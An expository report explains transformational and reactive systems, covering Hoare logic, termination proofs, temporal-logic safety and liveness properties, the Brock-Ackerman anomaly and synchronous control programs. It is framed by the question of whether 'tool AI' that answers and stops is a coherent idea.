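# Reactive and transformational systems, and whether "tool AI" is a program that answers and stops

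## Programs that return an answer and stop

Computer scientists distinguish transformational systems, which take an input, compute an output and stop, from reactive systems, which keep interacting with their environment. Lecture slides from the IT University of Copenhagen use the compiler as an example of a transformational system. A compiler reads a file of code written by a programmer, writes a file of instructions a machine can execute, and stops. An operating system, which shares a computer's processor, memory and devices among other programs, is reactive and should keep running for as long as people need the machine. Some people who worry about powerful AI hope to keep it like the compiler. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave this idea its usual name, "tool AI", meaning a system that computes an answer, displays it to a person and leaves the acting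 to that person. Whether this hope is sound depends on exactly what "stops" means, and on whether stopping is what makes a compiler harmless.

### State, environment and termination

A program is a finite text of instructions for a machine. Its input is what it receives from outside, and its output is what it sends back. The environment is everything outside the system's boundary that exchanges inputs and outputs with it, such as a person at a keyboard, a disk, or another program. The boundary is a choice, and in most of what follows it encloses the program and its working memory.

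The state is what the system retains from earlier steps that can affect later ones. In *A Formal Basis for the Specification of Concurrent Systems*, Lamport (2000) describes a program small enough to write out its state in full. It has two instructions, "set y to 7" and then "set x to x² + y", and its state consists of the values of x and y plus a marker for the next instruction. If x starts at −2 and y at 128, then after the first instruction x is still −2 and y is 7, and after the second x is 11. Those three states, in that order, make up one run of the program.

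A run terminates when it reaches a state from which the program takes no further step. Lamport points out that a halt instruction makes a computer cycle endlessly without doing anything, rather than turning it off, and that nobody can distinguish a program that has halted from one that continually does nothing. For convenience, *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) extends every finite run with endless copies of its last state, so that it can treat all runs as infinite. "The program has stopped" therefore means only that its state no longer changes. The machine may still have power, and it may be ready to start something else.

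### A relation between first states and last states

*Fifty years of Hoare's logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) defines the meaning of a program C at a starting state σ as the set of all states τ in which some run of C from σ terminates. The pairs (σ, τ) for every possible σ form a relation between initial and final states. If the program is deterministic, so that each state allows only one next step, the set has at most one member and the relation is a partial function, with no value at inputs on which the program runs forever.

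People describe a transformational system by the relation between its input and the output it delivers when it terminates. Harel (1987), in *Statecharts*, wrote that for such systems an input/output relation is "usually sufficient". It is not always sufficient, because it does not show whether the program can run forever. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* gives an example program that sets x to 1 and then enters a loop. On each pass, it may add 1 to x if x is above 0, or set x to 0 if x is above some fixed number k. The loop ends when neither move is available. Every run that terminates ends with x = 0, so the program has the same relation as the one-line program "set x to 0", even though it can go on adding 1 forever. A careful description therefore needs both the relation and the set of inputs from which every run terminates.

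### Hoare triples and a worked division

For a program of any size, people usually state a property of the first state and a property of the last instead of writing out the whole relation. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced a notation for this, now written {P} C {Q} and called a Hoare triple. P is the precondition, C the program and Q the postcondition.

The triple can be read as a claim of partial or total correctness. Partial correctness means that every run of C that starts in a state satisfying P ends in a state satisfying Q if it terminates. Total correctness also requires every such run to terminate. Hoare's rules prove only partial correctness. Manna and Pnueli (1975) extended his method to total correctness in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*.

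Partial correctness is much weaker than total correctness. A program that never terminates satisfies {P} C {Q} in the partial sense for every Q, including "0 = 1", because it has no terminating run that could serve as a counterexample.

Hoare's example was a program that divides x by y, both nonnegative whole numbers, by repeated subtraction. It leaves the quotient in q and the remainder in r:

```
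r := x;  q := 0;
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y;  q := 1 + q
```

With x = 17 and y = 5 the loop goes round three times.

| Passes completed | r | q | r + 5·q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 17 |

The proof relies on the last column never changing. The equation x = r + y·q is a loop invariant, which means that it holds before the loop starts and each pass preserves it. It holds at the start because r = x and q = 0. Each pass subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, which leaves the sum unchanged because (r − y) + y·(1 + q) = r + y·q. By Hoare's rule for loops, if the body of a loop preserves P whenever the loop's condition B is true, then on exit P still holds and B is false. So when this loop exits, x = r + y·q and r < y, as they should after division with remainder.

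If y is 0, the condition 0 ≤ r is always true, so the loop runs forever, increasing q while r stays the same. The invariant holds throughout. Hoare's theorem, which has no precondition, remains true here because it concerns only runs that finish. Filliâtre checks the program with the verification tool Why3 in *Euclidean division* and notes that Hoare does not prove termination.

Proving termination requires a second idea, which predates Hoare's paper. In a 1949 talk on checking programs, Alan Turing proposed that the programmer name a quantity that decreases continually and vanishes when the machine stops. For division, the quantity is r. Apt and Olderog assume that x ≥ 0 and y > 0 at the start and strengthen the invariant to include r ≥ 0 and y > 0. Each pass then lowers r by at least 1 but never below 0, so the loop must stop. The total correctness claim is {x ≥ 0 and y > 0} DIV {x = r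 + y·q and 0 ≤ r < y}, where DIV stands for the program above.

### What the description permits

If the relation between input and output is all that matters about a program, several convenient things follow.

One can test the program by giving it inputs and checking the outputs. If the program is deterministic, a single run shows what it will always return for that input, but not what it will return for others. If it divides 17 by 5 and returns 3 remainder 2 today, it will do the same tomorrow. Hoare complained in 1969 that programmers try a program on a reasonable variety of cases and then believe it will always work, and that this testing often took more than half the time of a project. Two 64-bit inputs have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, which is too many to test, but the invariant covers them all.

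If someone saves the input to a program that returns an answer and stops, they can run the program again and get the same output, which lets them investigate a bad answer later. This works only if the saved input includes everything that influenced the result, including any clock readings or file contents the program used as well as what the user typed.

Hoare stressed the advantage of being able to replace a subroutine with any other that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. Dividing a trillion by 3 takes about 333 billion steps by repeated subtraction, while binary long division meets the same specification in a few dozen. The replacement can also have a different relation, provided that it is at least as strict. *Refinement Calculus of Reactive Systems* (2014) compares a division statement that may return any number within a small tolerance of x/y with one that returns x/y exactly.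 Replacing the loose statement with the exact one doesn't affect the properties of the overall program. The reverse swap is risky, because something elsewhere may rely on exactness. The relation doesn't cover speed, memory use or power consumption, so two "equivalent" programs can differ in all of them.

Finally, Hoare's rule of composition applies to programs run in sequence. If {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q}, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}. For example, adding a line after the division program that reports "yes" when r is 0 and "no" otherwise gives a test for whether y divides x. Checking that line requires only the division program's postcondition, not its loop. But the rule assumes that C₂ starts in exactly the state in which C₁ ended, so nothing may change the state in between.

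### Hard cases

Some programs, such as those that flip coins, can return different answers for the same input. They still fit the definition, because it uses a relation, and a relation can pair one input with many outputs. If the probabilities matter, a function from each input to a probability distribution over outputs can describe the program. Replaying a run requires a record of the random bits, and if those bits count as part of the input, the program is an ordinary function again. A program can also make arbitrary choices internally and still return only one answer for each input. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* contains a program for the larger of two numbers that may take either branch when the two are equal, and it returns the same answer either way.

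The earlier program that may add 1 forever does stop if we assume fairness, meaning that a move that stays available from some point on must eventually happen. So whether the program terminates depends on both its text and whatever makes its choices.

The definition of a transformational system sets no time limit. A machine that makes a billion passes a second through Hoare's loop would need about a year to divide 31.5 quadrillion by 1, but the program would still be transformational. People who want an AI that stops presumably want it to stop fairly soon, which is a separate requirement.

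A transformational program can be run many times, starting afresh on each new input. A payroll program may run every month for years, but each run begins from the same starting point, and one relation between input and output describes them all. This usage is standard. The abstract of *Reactive animation* (2005) describes transformational systems as repeatedly carrying out their prescribed work for each new set of inputs. The description holds only if nothing carries over from one run to the next. If the program keeps a private file that alters next month's result, either the file has to be counted as part of the input and the output, or the relation from this month's figures to this month's payslips no longer describes the program adequately.

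*A program that writes to a disk while it runs* is the hardest of the four cases. Hoare's rules assume that evaluating an expression has no side effects, meaning that it changes nothing besides delivering a value, and he listed files, input/output and parallel execution among the areas he had not covered. If nothing else touches the disk until the program ends, the description is easy to repair by treating the disk's contents as part of the state and relating the contents before the run to those after it. If another program reads the disk halfway through, the intermediate contents have had effects that comparing the first and last states won't show, so the transformational description fails.

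Even for a program that returns an answer and stops, a specification constrains only the parts of the state that it mentions. A program that erases the disk and then loops forever is partially correct with respect to every specification. Total correctness rules that program out because it never stops, but a program that erases the disk, computes the right quotient and then stops is totally correct for division unless the postcondition mentions the disk.

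### Making sure that a program stops

Total correctness requires termination, and no general procedure can decide whether a program terminates. Suppose a program H always finished and correctly determined whether any program p halts on any given input. We could then write a program D that takes a program p, runs H to find out whether p halts when given its own text, and then loops forever if H returns "halts" and halts if H returns "loops". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H returned. This contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

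The result concerns all programs at once, so it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program halts. The division loop halts because r keeps shrinking. Other short programs are much harder to settle. A program that searches for an odd perfect number, an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, halts exactly if such a number exists, and mathematicians have worked on that question for centuries. The difficulty comes from unlimited memory. A deterministic program with a fixed, finite number of states must either halt or revisit a state, and if it revisits one it will loop forever, so in principle one can tell whether it halts by watching for a repeat. Real computers have far too many states for this to help much.

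Engineers mostly avoid the problem by imposing a limit. A counter n drops by 1 at every step of the program, and the program is stopped when n reaches 0. The combined system terminates on every input. Turing's proof applies with n as the shrinking quantity, so nobody has to understand the program itself. Hoare took a similar view of limits that the machine imposes. He thought that, apart from ruling out infinite loops, it was probably better to prove the conditional claim and rely on the system to give a warning if it had to abandon the run.

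A limit on the run weakens the postcondition to "Q holds, or the run hit its limit." How useful an abandoned run is depends on where it stops. If the division of 17 by 5 stops after two full passes, r = 7 and q = 2, which is unfinished but true, because 17 = 7 + 5·2. If it stops during the third pass, after the subtraction but before the addition, r = 2 and q = 2, which is wrong, because 2 + 5·2 = 12. Similarly, a program stopped while updating a file leaves the file half updated.

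A step limit cuts a deterministic program off at the same point every time, so replay still works. With a limit in seconds, the cutoff point depends on the machine's speed and what else it is running, so the same input may finish on one run and time out on another. Either kind of limit applies only to the computation it measures. If the program launches a second program that the limit doesn't cover, the second keeps running after the first is stopped.

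## Systems that keep interacting with their environment

Hoare's method compares the state before a run with the state after it, so it is nearly useless for a program whose runs never end. If one operating system works for years and another freezes as soon as it starts, neither terminates, so every claim of partial correctness is true of both and every claim of total correctness is false of both. To distinguish them, a specification has to cover what happens during the run.

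### The avionics engineers and the button

In *Statecharts in the Making*, Harel (2009) describes how this problem came up on the Lavi, a fighter aircraft that Israel Aircraft Industries was building. In late 1982 the company's software methods specialist, Jonah Lavi (no relation to the aircraft), told Harel that the avionics engineers were in trouble. Harel, who taught at the Weizmann Institute of Science, began to spend Thursdays with them.

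The engineers knew their specialties well, and the radar people could write down the exact algorithm that measured the distance to a target. But when Harel asked "What happens when this button is pressed?", someone would open a two-volume specification and look up the clause. Harel would ask if the clause still applied when an infrared missile was locked on a ground target, and someone would find a different answer in the other volume. By the fifth or sixth question the engineers had to call the air force, and by the eighth or ninth the air force didn't know either. Harel worried that a low-level programmer working on some remote part of the code would end up deciding how the aircraft behaved without realising it.

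The distance algorithm is transformational, since it turns a radar signal into a number. The button can't be described this way, because the right response to a press depends on what happened before it. The engineers already described the button by saying that it switches the aircraft from air-ground mode to air-air mode, unless the radar has locked on to something on the ground. Harel recognised in such descriptions a finite-state machine, a list of states with rules for which event leads from one state to another.

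Listing every state was hopeless because the number of states multiplies with each independent setting. Ten on-off settings give 1,024 combinations. Harel's diagrams, which he called statecharts, nest states inside larger states and place independent groups side by side, so the ten settings need only ten small diagrams. Any statechart can be expanded into an ordinary state machine, so the notation adds no expressive power, but it is far shorter and apparently easy to read. An air force pilot who had never seen a state diagram walked in on one session, studied the blackboard for a couple of minutes and found a misplaced arrow.

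Harel and Pnueli (1985), in *On the Development of Reactive Systems*, gave the name "reactive" to the broad class of systems whose behaviour was hardest to describe satisfactorily, and recommended statecharts for them. Harel and Amir Pnueli, colleagues at the Weizmann Institute, had a stake in the recommendation. A year earlier they had co-founded Ad Cad, a company that helped fund the research and went on to build a statechart tool.

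Five years later, *STATEMATE* (Harel, Lachover and colleagues, 1990) illustrated the problem with a cash machine. A conventional design lists the machine's activities and the data that can pass between them. It may show that an account number can go from the activity that identifies the customer to the one that reports the balance, but not when, how often, or in response to what. These details matter in a reactive system, so its specification has to relate inputs and outputs over time.

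### A set of runs

Manna and Pnueli define reactive systems as those whose role is "to maintain an ongoing interaction with their environment", rather than to produce a final result on termination. Their examples are operating systems and programs that control industrial plants, and in a later book they add air traffic control and train control.

The definition concerns what the system is for, so it doesn't depend on whether the system ever halts. An operating system is still reactive even if its owner shuts it down every night. Hoare's division program runs forever when the divisor is 0, but it doesn't interact with anything while it runs, so it is a transformational program that has gone wrong.

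A lift that serves two floors is about the simplest reactive system that people use. Here is the start of one of its runs.

| Moment | What happens | Position | Doors | Unanswered call upstairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | downstairs | open | no |
| 1 | someone upstairs presses the button | downstairs | open | yes |
| 2 | the doors close | downstairs | closed | yes |
| 3 | the lift sets off | between floors | closed | yes |
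| 4 | the lift arrives | upstairs | closed | yes |
| 5 | the doors open | upstairs | open | no |

The person makes the move at moment 1, and the lift makes the rest. Other runs begin differently because people press the button at other times, two people press at once, or nobody does. Some systems can also respond in more than one way, such as by answering either of two simultaneous calls first. So in this approach, the meaning of the system is the set of all the runs that it and its environment can produce together.

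A lift's behaviour has to be described as a set of whole runs, because the intermediate states affect what comes next. Someone who sees the doors open steps in and presses another button, which they wouldn't have done if the doors had stayed shut. A description of only the first and last states would leave out this exchange, which is the lift's purpose, and there may be no last state.

A terminating program fits the same scheme if we repeat its last state forever. If we record (r, q) once per pass, dividing 17 by 5 gives the run (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2), (2, 3), (2, 3), (2, 3) and so on. A property is any set of infinite runs, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. For example, "the value of x never decreases" is a property. A run in which x starts 0, 2, 1 does not belong to it, and a run in which x starts 0, 2, 3 belongs only if x never decreases later.

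Manna and Pnueli point out that someone can then specify a system by listing properties, without deciding how the system will achieve them. An engineer can check each property separately, and can add or drop one without rewriting the others. But it's easy to leave out a property the system needs.

### Safety, liveness and the operators of temporal logic

In 1977 Lamport proposed sorting such requirements into two kinds. A safety property states that some bad thing never happens, such as a lift moving with its doors open. A liveness property states that some good thing eventually happens, such as the lift answering each call. "Safety" is a technical term here and need not involve harm, so a requirement that a program never print the letter q is also a safety property.

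Watching a system for a finite time can show that it violates a safety property, but not that it violates a liveness property. Suppose an inspector watches a lift for an hour. If it moves with its doors open, it has violated a safety property, and nothing that happens afterwards can change that. But if a call goes unanswered for the whole hour, the liveness property that every call is eventually answered may still hold, because the lift might come later.

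Most passengers presumably care about a version of the liveness property with a deadline, such as "The lift arrives within 60 seconds of every call." That version is a safety property, because an inspector with a watch can detect a violation at the sixty-first second.

Pnueli proposed in 1977 that programmers state such requirements in temporal logic, and Manna and Pnueli (1981), in *Verification of Concurrent Programs*, present it as a tool for reasoning about sequences of states. Temporal logic adds two main operators to ordinary logic. □p, "always p", is true at a given moment of a run if p is true then and at every later moment. ◇p, "eventually p", is true at a given moment if p is true then or at some later moment. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at moment 0. The two lift requirements become:

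```
□(moving → doors closed)
□(call upstairs → ◇(lift upstairs with doors open))
```

In the run above, the call upstairs goes unanswered from moment 1 to moment 4. At moment 5 the lift is upstairs with its doors open, so this part of the run is consistent with the second formula. Without the outer □, the formula would cover only a call already waiting at moment 0, and a lift that answered that call and ignored all later ones would satisfy it.

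### The specification that nobody can violate by doing nothing

Manna and Pnueli's example of an incomplete specification is mutual exclusion. Two programs share something that only one of them may use at a time, such as a bank record that both need to update. The part of each program that uses the record is its critical section. The obvious requirement is that the two are never in their critical sections together:

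```
□ not (in₁ and in₂)
```

A system in which neither program ever gets in satisfies this perfectly. So does a computer with its power off. The specification lacks a liveness property, which is that a program that asks to enter eventually does so:

```
□(ask₁ → ◇in₁)        □(ask₂ → ◇in₂)
```

A less trivial attempt, in which the programs take turns, shows why both halves need checking. A shared variable called turn starts at 1. Program 1 may enter only when turn is 1, and sets it to 2 on leaving. Program 2 may enter only when turn is 2, and sets it to 1 on leaving.

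Safety is easy to prove with an invariant, much like Hoare's loop invariant. The invariant is "if program 1 is inside then turn = 1, and if program 2 is inside then turn = 2". It holds at the start because nobody is inside. Entering preserves it because a program can enter only when turn has the right value. Leaving preserves it because only the program inside changes turn, and it does so on its way out. Since turn can't be 1 and 2 at once, the programs are never inside together.

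Liveness fails, though. If program 1 uses the record and later requests it again, it has to wait for program 2 to take its turn. If program 2 never requests the record, program 1 waits forever. One repair is to have each program signal its requests, so that a program waits only when the other has also requested the record and has priority. The proof must still assume that a program always leaves its critical section eventually.

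According to Manna and Pnueli, adding the liveness property makes the specification complete, so that it admits only satisfactory solutions. That seems too strong, because a system in which each request waits a thousand years also satisfies both formulas. A user of the bank would need a deadline as well.

### How partial and total correctness fit in

The two readings of a Hoare triple are special cases of these properties. Here "stopped" means that the program has finished, and we consider only runs that start in a state satisfying the precondition P. Partial correctness is the safety property □(stopped → Q), since the bad thing is to stop with a wrong answer. Termination is the liveness property ◇stopped, and total correctness requires both. When the divisor is 0, Hoare's program never stops, so it satisfies the first formula and violates the second.

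Manna and Pnueli cite a result that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove a safety property, one shows that a condition holds at the start and that each step preserves it. To prove a liveness property, one finds a quantity that measures the distance from the good event and keeps shrinking, as r does in the division program and the number of floors still to travel does in a lift.

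The only liveness property a terminating program usually needs is termination. Reactive systems need a much wider range, so Manna and Pnueli proposed a finer classification.

### Always, at least once, infinitely often, from some point on

They sort properties by how often something good must be true. "Good" here means a condition that one can check at each moment by looking at the run so far.

| Class | The good condition holds | Formula | Example | What finite watching can settle |
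|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | always | □p | the lift never moves with its doors open | can refute it |
| Guarantee | at least once | ◇p | the division program stops | can confirm it |
| Recurrence | infinitely often | □◇p | again and again, no call upstairs is waiting | neither |
| Persistence | from some point on | ◇□p | the doorway eventually clears and stays clear | neither |

The formula □◇p means that at every moment there is a later one at which p holds, so p holds infinitely often. Reversing the operators gives ◇□p, which means that from some moment on, p always holds. If p means that a light is on, a light that blinks forever satisfies □◇p but not ◇□p, because it always goes off again.

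The requirement that the lift answer every call upstairs belongs to the recurrence class, though its formula looks different. If the lift answers every call, then each time it opens its doors upstairs no call is left waiting there, so there are infinitely many moments with no call waiting. If calls eventually stop, no call is waiting at any moment after the last answer. Conversely, if there are infinitely many moments with no call waiting, no call waits forever.

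The negation of a safety property is a guarantee property, because a safety property fails exactly when something bad happens at least once. Similarly, the negation of a recurrence property is a persistence property. For example, the requirement that the upstairs call light be off infinitely often fails exactly when the light eventually stays on forever.

The last two classes also contain the first two. For example, "the doors have always been closed in motion" means the same as "infinitely often, the record so far contains no violation", because a single violation would remain in the record at every later moment. The classes therefore form a hierarchy, whereas safety and liveness overlap only in trivial cases.

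Persistence is useful for stating what a system may assume about its environment. If a passenger can hold the doors open forever, no controller can make sure that the lift answers calls from the other floor. An engineer can promise only something conditional:

```
◇□(doorway clear) → □(call upstairs → ◇(lift upstairs with doors open))
```

The formula requires the lift to answer every call if the doorway is clear from some point on. It doesn't require this if people keep blocking the doors from time to time. Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether that is good enough.

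### Two components with the same inputs and outputs

An input-output relation is a simpler way to describe a reactive component, but it can leave out something essential. J. D. Brock and W. B. Ackerman published a small example showing this in 1981. The relation lists, for each sequence of inputs the component may receive over its whole life, the sequences of outputs it may give. It is like the relation that describes a transformational program, but with sequences in place of single values.

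The example consists of two components, A and B, that pass numbers along channels. Each has a left input, a right input and one output. Inside, they are the same except for the last stage:

- A doubler on each input takes the first number that arrives there and sends on two copies of it.
- A merger takes numbers one at a time from the two doublers, in whatever order they become available.
- The last stage passes on the first two numbers that come out of the merger and ignores the rest. In A, it emits each number at once. In B, it holds the first number until it has the second, and then emits both.

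If 5 arrives on the left and 6 on the right, the doublers produce two 5s and two 6s, which the merger can interleave in six ways: 5566, 5656, 5665, 6556, 6565 and 6655. Only the first two numbers get through, so the output is 55, 56, 65 or 66. The full relation, for any numbers x and y, is as follows.

| Left input | Right input | Possible outputs of A | Possible outputs of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | none | none |
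| x | none | xx | xx |
| none | y | yy | yy |
| x | y | xx, xy, yx, yy | xx, xy, yx, yy |

The difference between A and B is never visible here. It would be if a single number reached B's last stage and got stuck, but the doubler outputs two numbers for each one it receives.

Now connect the output back to the right input through a device that adds 1, and send a single 5 into the left input.

With A, the doubler turns the 5 into two 5s. The right side is still empty, so the merger must take a 5 first, and A emits it at once. The device adds 1 and sends a 6 to the right input, where the other doubler turns it into two 6s. If the second 5 is slow to reach the merger, the merger can take either that 5 or a 6 next. The output can therefore be 55 or 56.

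With B, the merger also has to take a 5 first, but B holds it. Nothing has come out yet, so the device has nothing to add 1 to, and the right side stays empty. The next number can only be the second 5, after which B emits 55. The resulting 6 arrives too late to change this, so 55 is the only possible output.

Kok's *Denotational Semantics of Nets with Nondeterminism* gives a version in which the input is 1 and the doublers and the last stage handle every number that arrives. Of the two components, only the first can be used to build a network that can produce a sequence beginning 1, 2.

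So components A and B have identical relations but give different results in the same surroundings. No rule for connecting components could get both results right from the relation alone, because it would have to give the same answer for A and B.

The table is wrong for B because it doesn't show the order in which inputs and outputs must occur. Suppose that B's output were 56. The device would turn this into 6 and 7, so 6 would be the first number to arrive on the right. The last row of the table allows 56 when the inputs are 5 and 6. But B emits nothing until it has collected both of its numbers, so the 6 would have to arrive before the output that produced it.

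The two components do differ in their runs. A has a run in which a 5 enters on the left, a 5 comes out, a 6 enters on the right, and a 6 comes out. B has no such run, because it has already fixed its second number by the time it emits its first.

This affects how people can build systems from parts. Hoare valued being able to replace a subroutine with any other that meets the same specification. But an engineer who relied on the table to replace B with A would change what the larger system can do. Testing the component alone, by sending in complete inputs and recording complete outputs, would not reveal the difference.

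### How general the example is

Any shared resource needs something like the merger. Suppose two offices share a printer, and the order in which it serves them can depend on what they send but not on when they send it. If the rule puts the first office's job first, the second office's job has to wait until the first office sends something, which may never happen. To avoid this, the printer has to take jobs roughly as they arrive, so its output depends on timing as well as content. *Compositional Relational Semantics for Indeterminate Dataflow Networks* notes that Brock and Ackerman's components need only a weak form of merging, so their result applies to essentially any interesting class of networks whose inputs do not fully determine their behaviour.

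The problem disappears without that indeterminacy. Gilles Kahn showed in 1974 how to describe networks of deterministic components by functions from input sequences to output sequences. A component that keeps a running total, for example, turns 3, 4, 5 into 3, 7, 12 whether the numbers arrive a second or a year apart. If a feedback loop delivers a number sooner, the component produces the same outputs sooner. So a system can interact with its environment indefinitely and still have an adequate input-output description, if it is deterministic and the description covers its whole history.

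Timing also causes no trouble if the description includes it. *Network algebra for synchronous dataflow* (2013) contrasts networks whose parts work independently, where the Brock-Ackerman anomaly arises, with networks that have a global clock, where data always pass through a connection between two ticks. It describes the theory of the clocked networks as "rather simple and unproblematic".

A defender of input-output relations could therefore reply that the order of events is part of the input and output, and that the table for A and B just left it out. That's fair, and several repairs take this approach. Brock and Ackerman added to each input-output pair a record of which numbers had to come before others, and called the result a scenario. *A relational model of non-deterministic dataflow* (2004) keeps much of the relational picture by replacing ordinary relations with a more general mathematical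 object. But a relation that includes the order of events is already close to a set of runs.

Adding a record of every internal step to a component's input-output description would be enough to predict its behaviour in a larger network, but it would also distinguish components that behave identically in all surroundings. In *A Fully Abstract Semantics for Data Flow Nets*, Kok instead divides each input and output sequence into successive chunks, some possibly empty, so that the description can show that an output came before a particular input. Kok proves that this is the minimum addition needed, because whenever two networks differ in this description, replacing one with the other in some larger network changes the plain input-output behaviour.

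## One machine, two descriptions: boundary, time scale and pace

Hoare's division program is clearly transformational and the lift is clearly reactive, but most software fits either description, depending on where one draws the system's boundary and how long one watches it. A sensible choice of boundary depends on the task at hand.

### A terminating sort with reactive parts

Suppose two worker programs, A and B, sort eight numbers together. A starts with 5, 2, 8 and 1, and B starts with 7, 3, 6 and 4. In each round A sends B its largest number and B sends A its smallest. A keeps the smaller of the two and B keeps the larger. When a round changes nothing, each worker puts its four numbers in order and stops.

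| Round | A sends | B sends | A holds afterwards | B holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 5, 2, 3, 1 | 7, 8, 6, 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 7, 8, 6, 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 7, 8, 6, 5 |

Anyone who gives this program a list and collects the sorted list can treat the program as transformational. It always stops, because each round that changes anything lowers the sum of A's numbers (here from 16 to 11 to 10), and that sum can't fall below the sum of the four smallest numbers in the list.

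Worker A on its own doesn't fit that description, because its starting numbers don't determine that it ends with 1, 2, 3 and 4. We also can't treat B's messages as an input that A has from the start, because they depend on A's messages. For example, if B had started with 3, 20, 21 and 22, it would have sent back in round 2 the 8 that A sent in round 1. The order of messages matters too. If each worker waited to receive a number before sending one, both would wait forever.

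Concurrent programs have several processes running at once. Manna and Pnueli count them all as reactive because, whatever the whole program is for, one has to study each component through the interaction it maintains with the others.

*Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 1993) limits this point to processes that interact. If they do, even a program that computes a single output from a single input must be viewed as reactive. If each process computes a separate part of the output without communicating, essentially the same proof techniques work as for a program that does one thing at a time. For example, A and B could each sort their own four numbers, and a third program could merge the two lists once both had finished. Hoare's rules would then be enough for each part. According to Lamport, the big leap for formal methods turned out to be the one to reactive systems,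 although computer scientists had expected it to be the one from doing one thing at a time to doing many at once.

Lamport's conclusion about interacting processes concerns how to prove them correct. Someone proving that the sort with messages is correct has to work out what remains true throughout the run, including while a number is in transit between the two workers, whereas someone using the finished sort needs only its postcondition. So the person who writes the sort and the person who calls it can reasonably describe the same program differently.

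### A reactive server with terminating parts

A web server is reactive, but the programs that handle its requests terminate. The server may run for months, accepting requests from thousands of browsers. Programmers mostly write handlers, small programs that each deal with one request. In the web library of the Go programming language, a handler should write its reply and then return, which signals that the request is finished. So a handler is much like a compiler, in that it takes a request, produces a page and ends.

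Some of the software that controls aircraft and power stations has the same structure. In *Software Implementation of Synchronous Programs*, André, Boulanger and Girault describe how a compiler can turn a control program into a single function. They class this function as transformational because it runs only when called and then terminates. A loop around the function supplies the reactive behaviour. In the version most common in industry, used in the flight controller of the Airbus A340, the loop reads the inputs, computes the next state and emits the outputs at each tick of a regular clock.

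Each pass is transformational only because engineers keep its inputs fixed while it runs. If a pass read the temperature twice and a new value arrived between the two readings, the pass would calculate with two different values. André and colleagues therefore store new inputs in buffers, from which the program reads each input at most once per pass.

Handlers that share data have the same problem. Suppose a bookshop has one copy of a book left and two customers order it at the same moment. Each handler reads "1 in stock" and accepts the order, so the shop sells a book it doesn't have. If a handler runs alone, we can describe it completely by relating the request and the stock before to the page and the stock after. Two overlapping handlers can produce a result that this relation doesn't allow. Database transactions prevent this by making overlapping handlers give the same result as if they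 had run one after the other.

### Three seconds or an afternoon

Many compilers can either run once and stop, or watch a folder and recompile whenever a file changes. Suppose a programmer leaves one watching all afternoon. She saves a file, and three seconds later the compiler reports a missing bracket on line 40. She adds the bracket and saves again, and it reports an unknown name on line 52. Within those three seconds, the compiler only turns source code into a program or an error report. Over the afternoon, it is part of an ongoing interaction in which each report affects what she saves next, and there is no final result.

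She could have had much the same exchange by running the compiler by hand forty times, so watching the folder isn't what makes the compiler reactive over the afternoon. Watching means that a change in the folder is enough to start a run, without anyone deciding to compile. If the compiler writes its output into the folder it watches, and nobody has told it to ignore the new file, that file sets off another compilation, which writes another file, and so on until someone intervenes. Each compilation terminates, so a proof that the compiler is totally correct would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover the loop.

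A coarser time scale leaves out small steps, and Lamport gives an example of when this is legitimate. A clock displays hours, minutes and seconds. If we ignore the seconds, its successive states may read 11:23, 11:23, 11:23, 11:24. This clock should satisfy the specification of a clock that shows only hours and minutes, and it does, as long as the specification allows a state to repeat. Likewise, we can treat a three-second compilation as one step from source code to finished program if nothing else uses the half-written output in the meantime.

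### Who sets the pace

Gérard Berry, one of the developers of Esterel, a language for control programs, pays attention to speed as well. Berry (2000), in *The Esterel v5 Language Primer*, divides computerised systems into three classes:

- Transformational systems compute output values from input values "and then stop".
- Interactive systems constantly interact with their environment, but "the computers can be viewed as the masters of the interaction". A user asks for a service and the system delivers it when it can, as operating systems and databases do.
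- Reactive systems respond continuously to stimuli and "must react at a pace that is dictated by the environment". Berry's examples are process controllers and signal processors.

A slow database gives the user the same answer later, but a slow flight controller responds after the aircraft has already moved. André and colleagues give two conditions that are enough to guarantee that a clock-driven program keeps up with its inputs. First, the interval between ticks must be longer than the longest pass, including the time spent collecting inputs, so that each pass finishes before the next begins. If a pass takes at most 4 milliseconds, the clock could tick every 10 milliseconds. Second, successive signals from any one sensor must be further apart than that interval. If a button sends two signals 6 milliseconds apart, both may arrive between the same two ticks. The buffer keeps only the newer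 one, so the controller misses a press. This loss is harmless for a temperature reading, because the controller needs only the newest value.

Whether a program keeps up depends on its surroundings as well as its code, so the same controller can be fast enough on one processor and too slow on another. Berry points out that no large system falls entirely into one class. A bank has transformational payroll programs, interactive access to its client databases, and reactive cash machines. Even calling the cash machine reactive is debatable, because customers will wait while it counts the notes but won't type more slowly to suit the keypad.

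Halbwachs (1993), in *Synchronous Programming of Reactive Systems*, uses the same narrow sense of "reactive" and counts operating systems as interactive. Harel and Pnueli's original sense is wider and covers both of Berry's last two classes. Harel and colleagues, for instance, include interactive software alongside real-time systems. An operating system is therefore reactive in Pnueli's sense but not in Halbwachs's, though they presumably agree about what it does.

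From here on, this report uses "reactive" in the wide sense, because the narrow sense would exclude a system whose user waits for each answer, acts on it and comes back with a different request. Whether a system also has to keep up with its environment is a separate question.

### Is a relative distinction empty?

If a compiler is transformational over three seconds and reactive over an afternoon, one might suspect that neither word describes the compiler itself. One could also make any reactive system non-reactive by widening its boundary. If a lift system includes its passengers, for example, nobody remains outside for it to interact with.

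A relative question can still have a definite answer. On the Danube, Vienna is upstream of Budapest and downstream of Linz. Similarly, once someone has specified what the system is and what an observer can see of it, how the system works determines whether a relation between input and final output describes it adequately.

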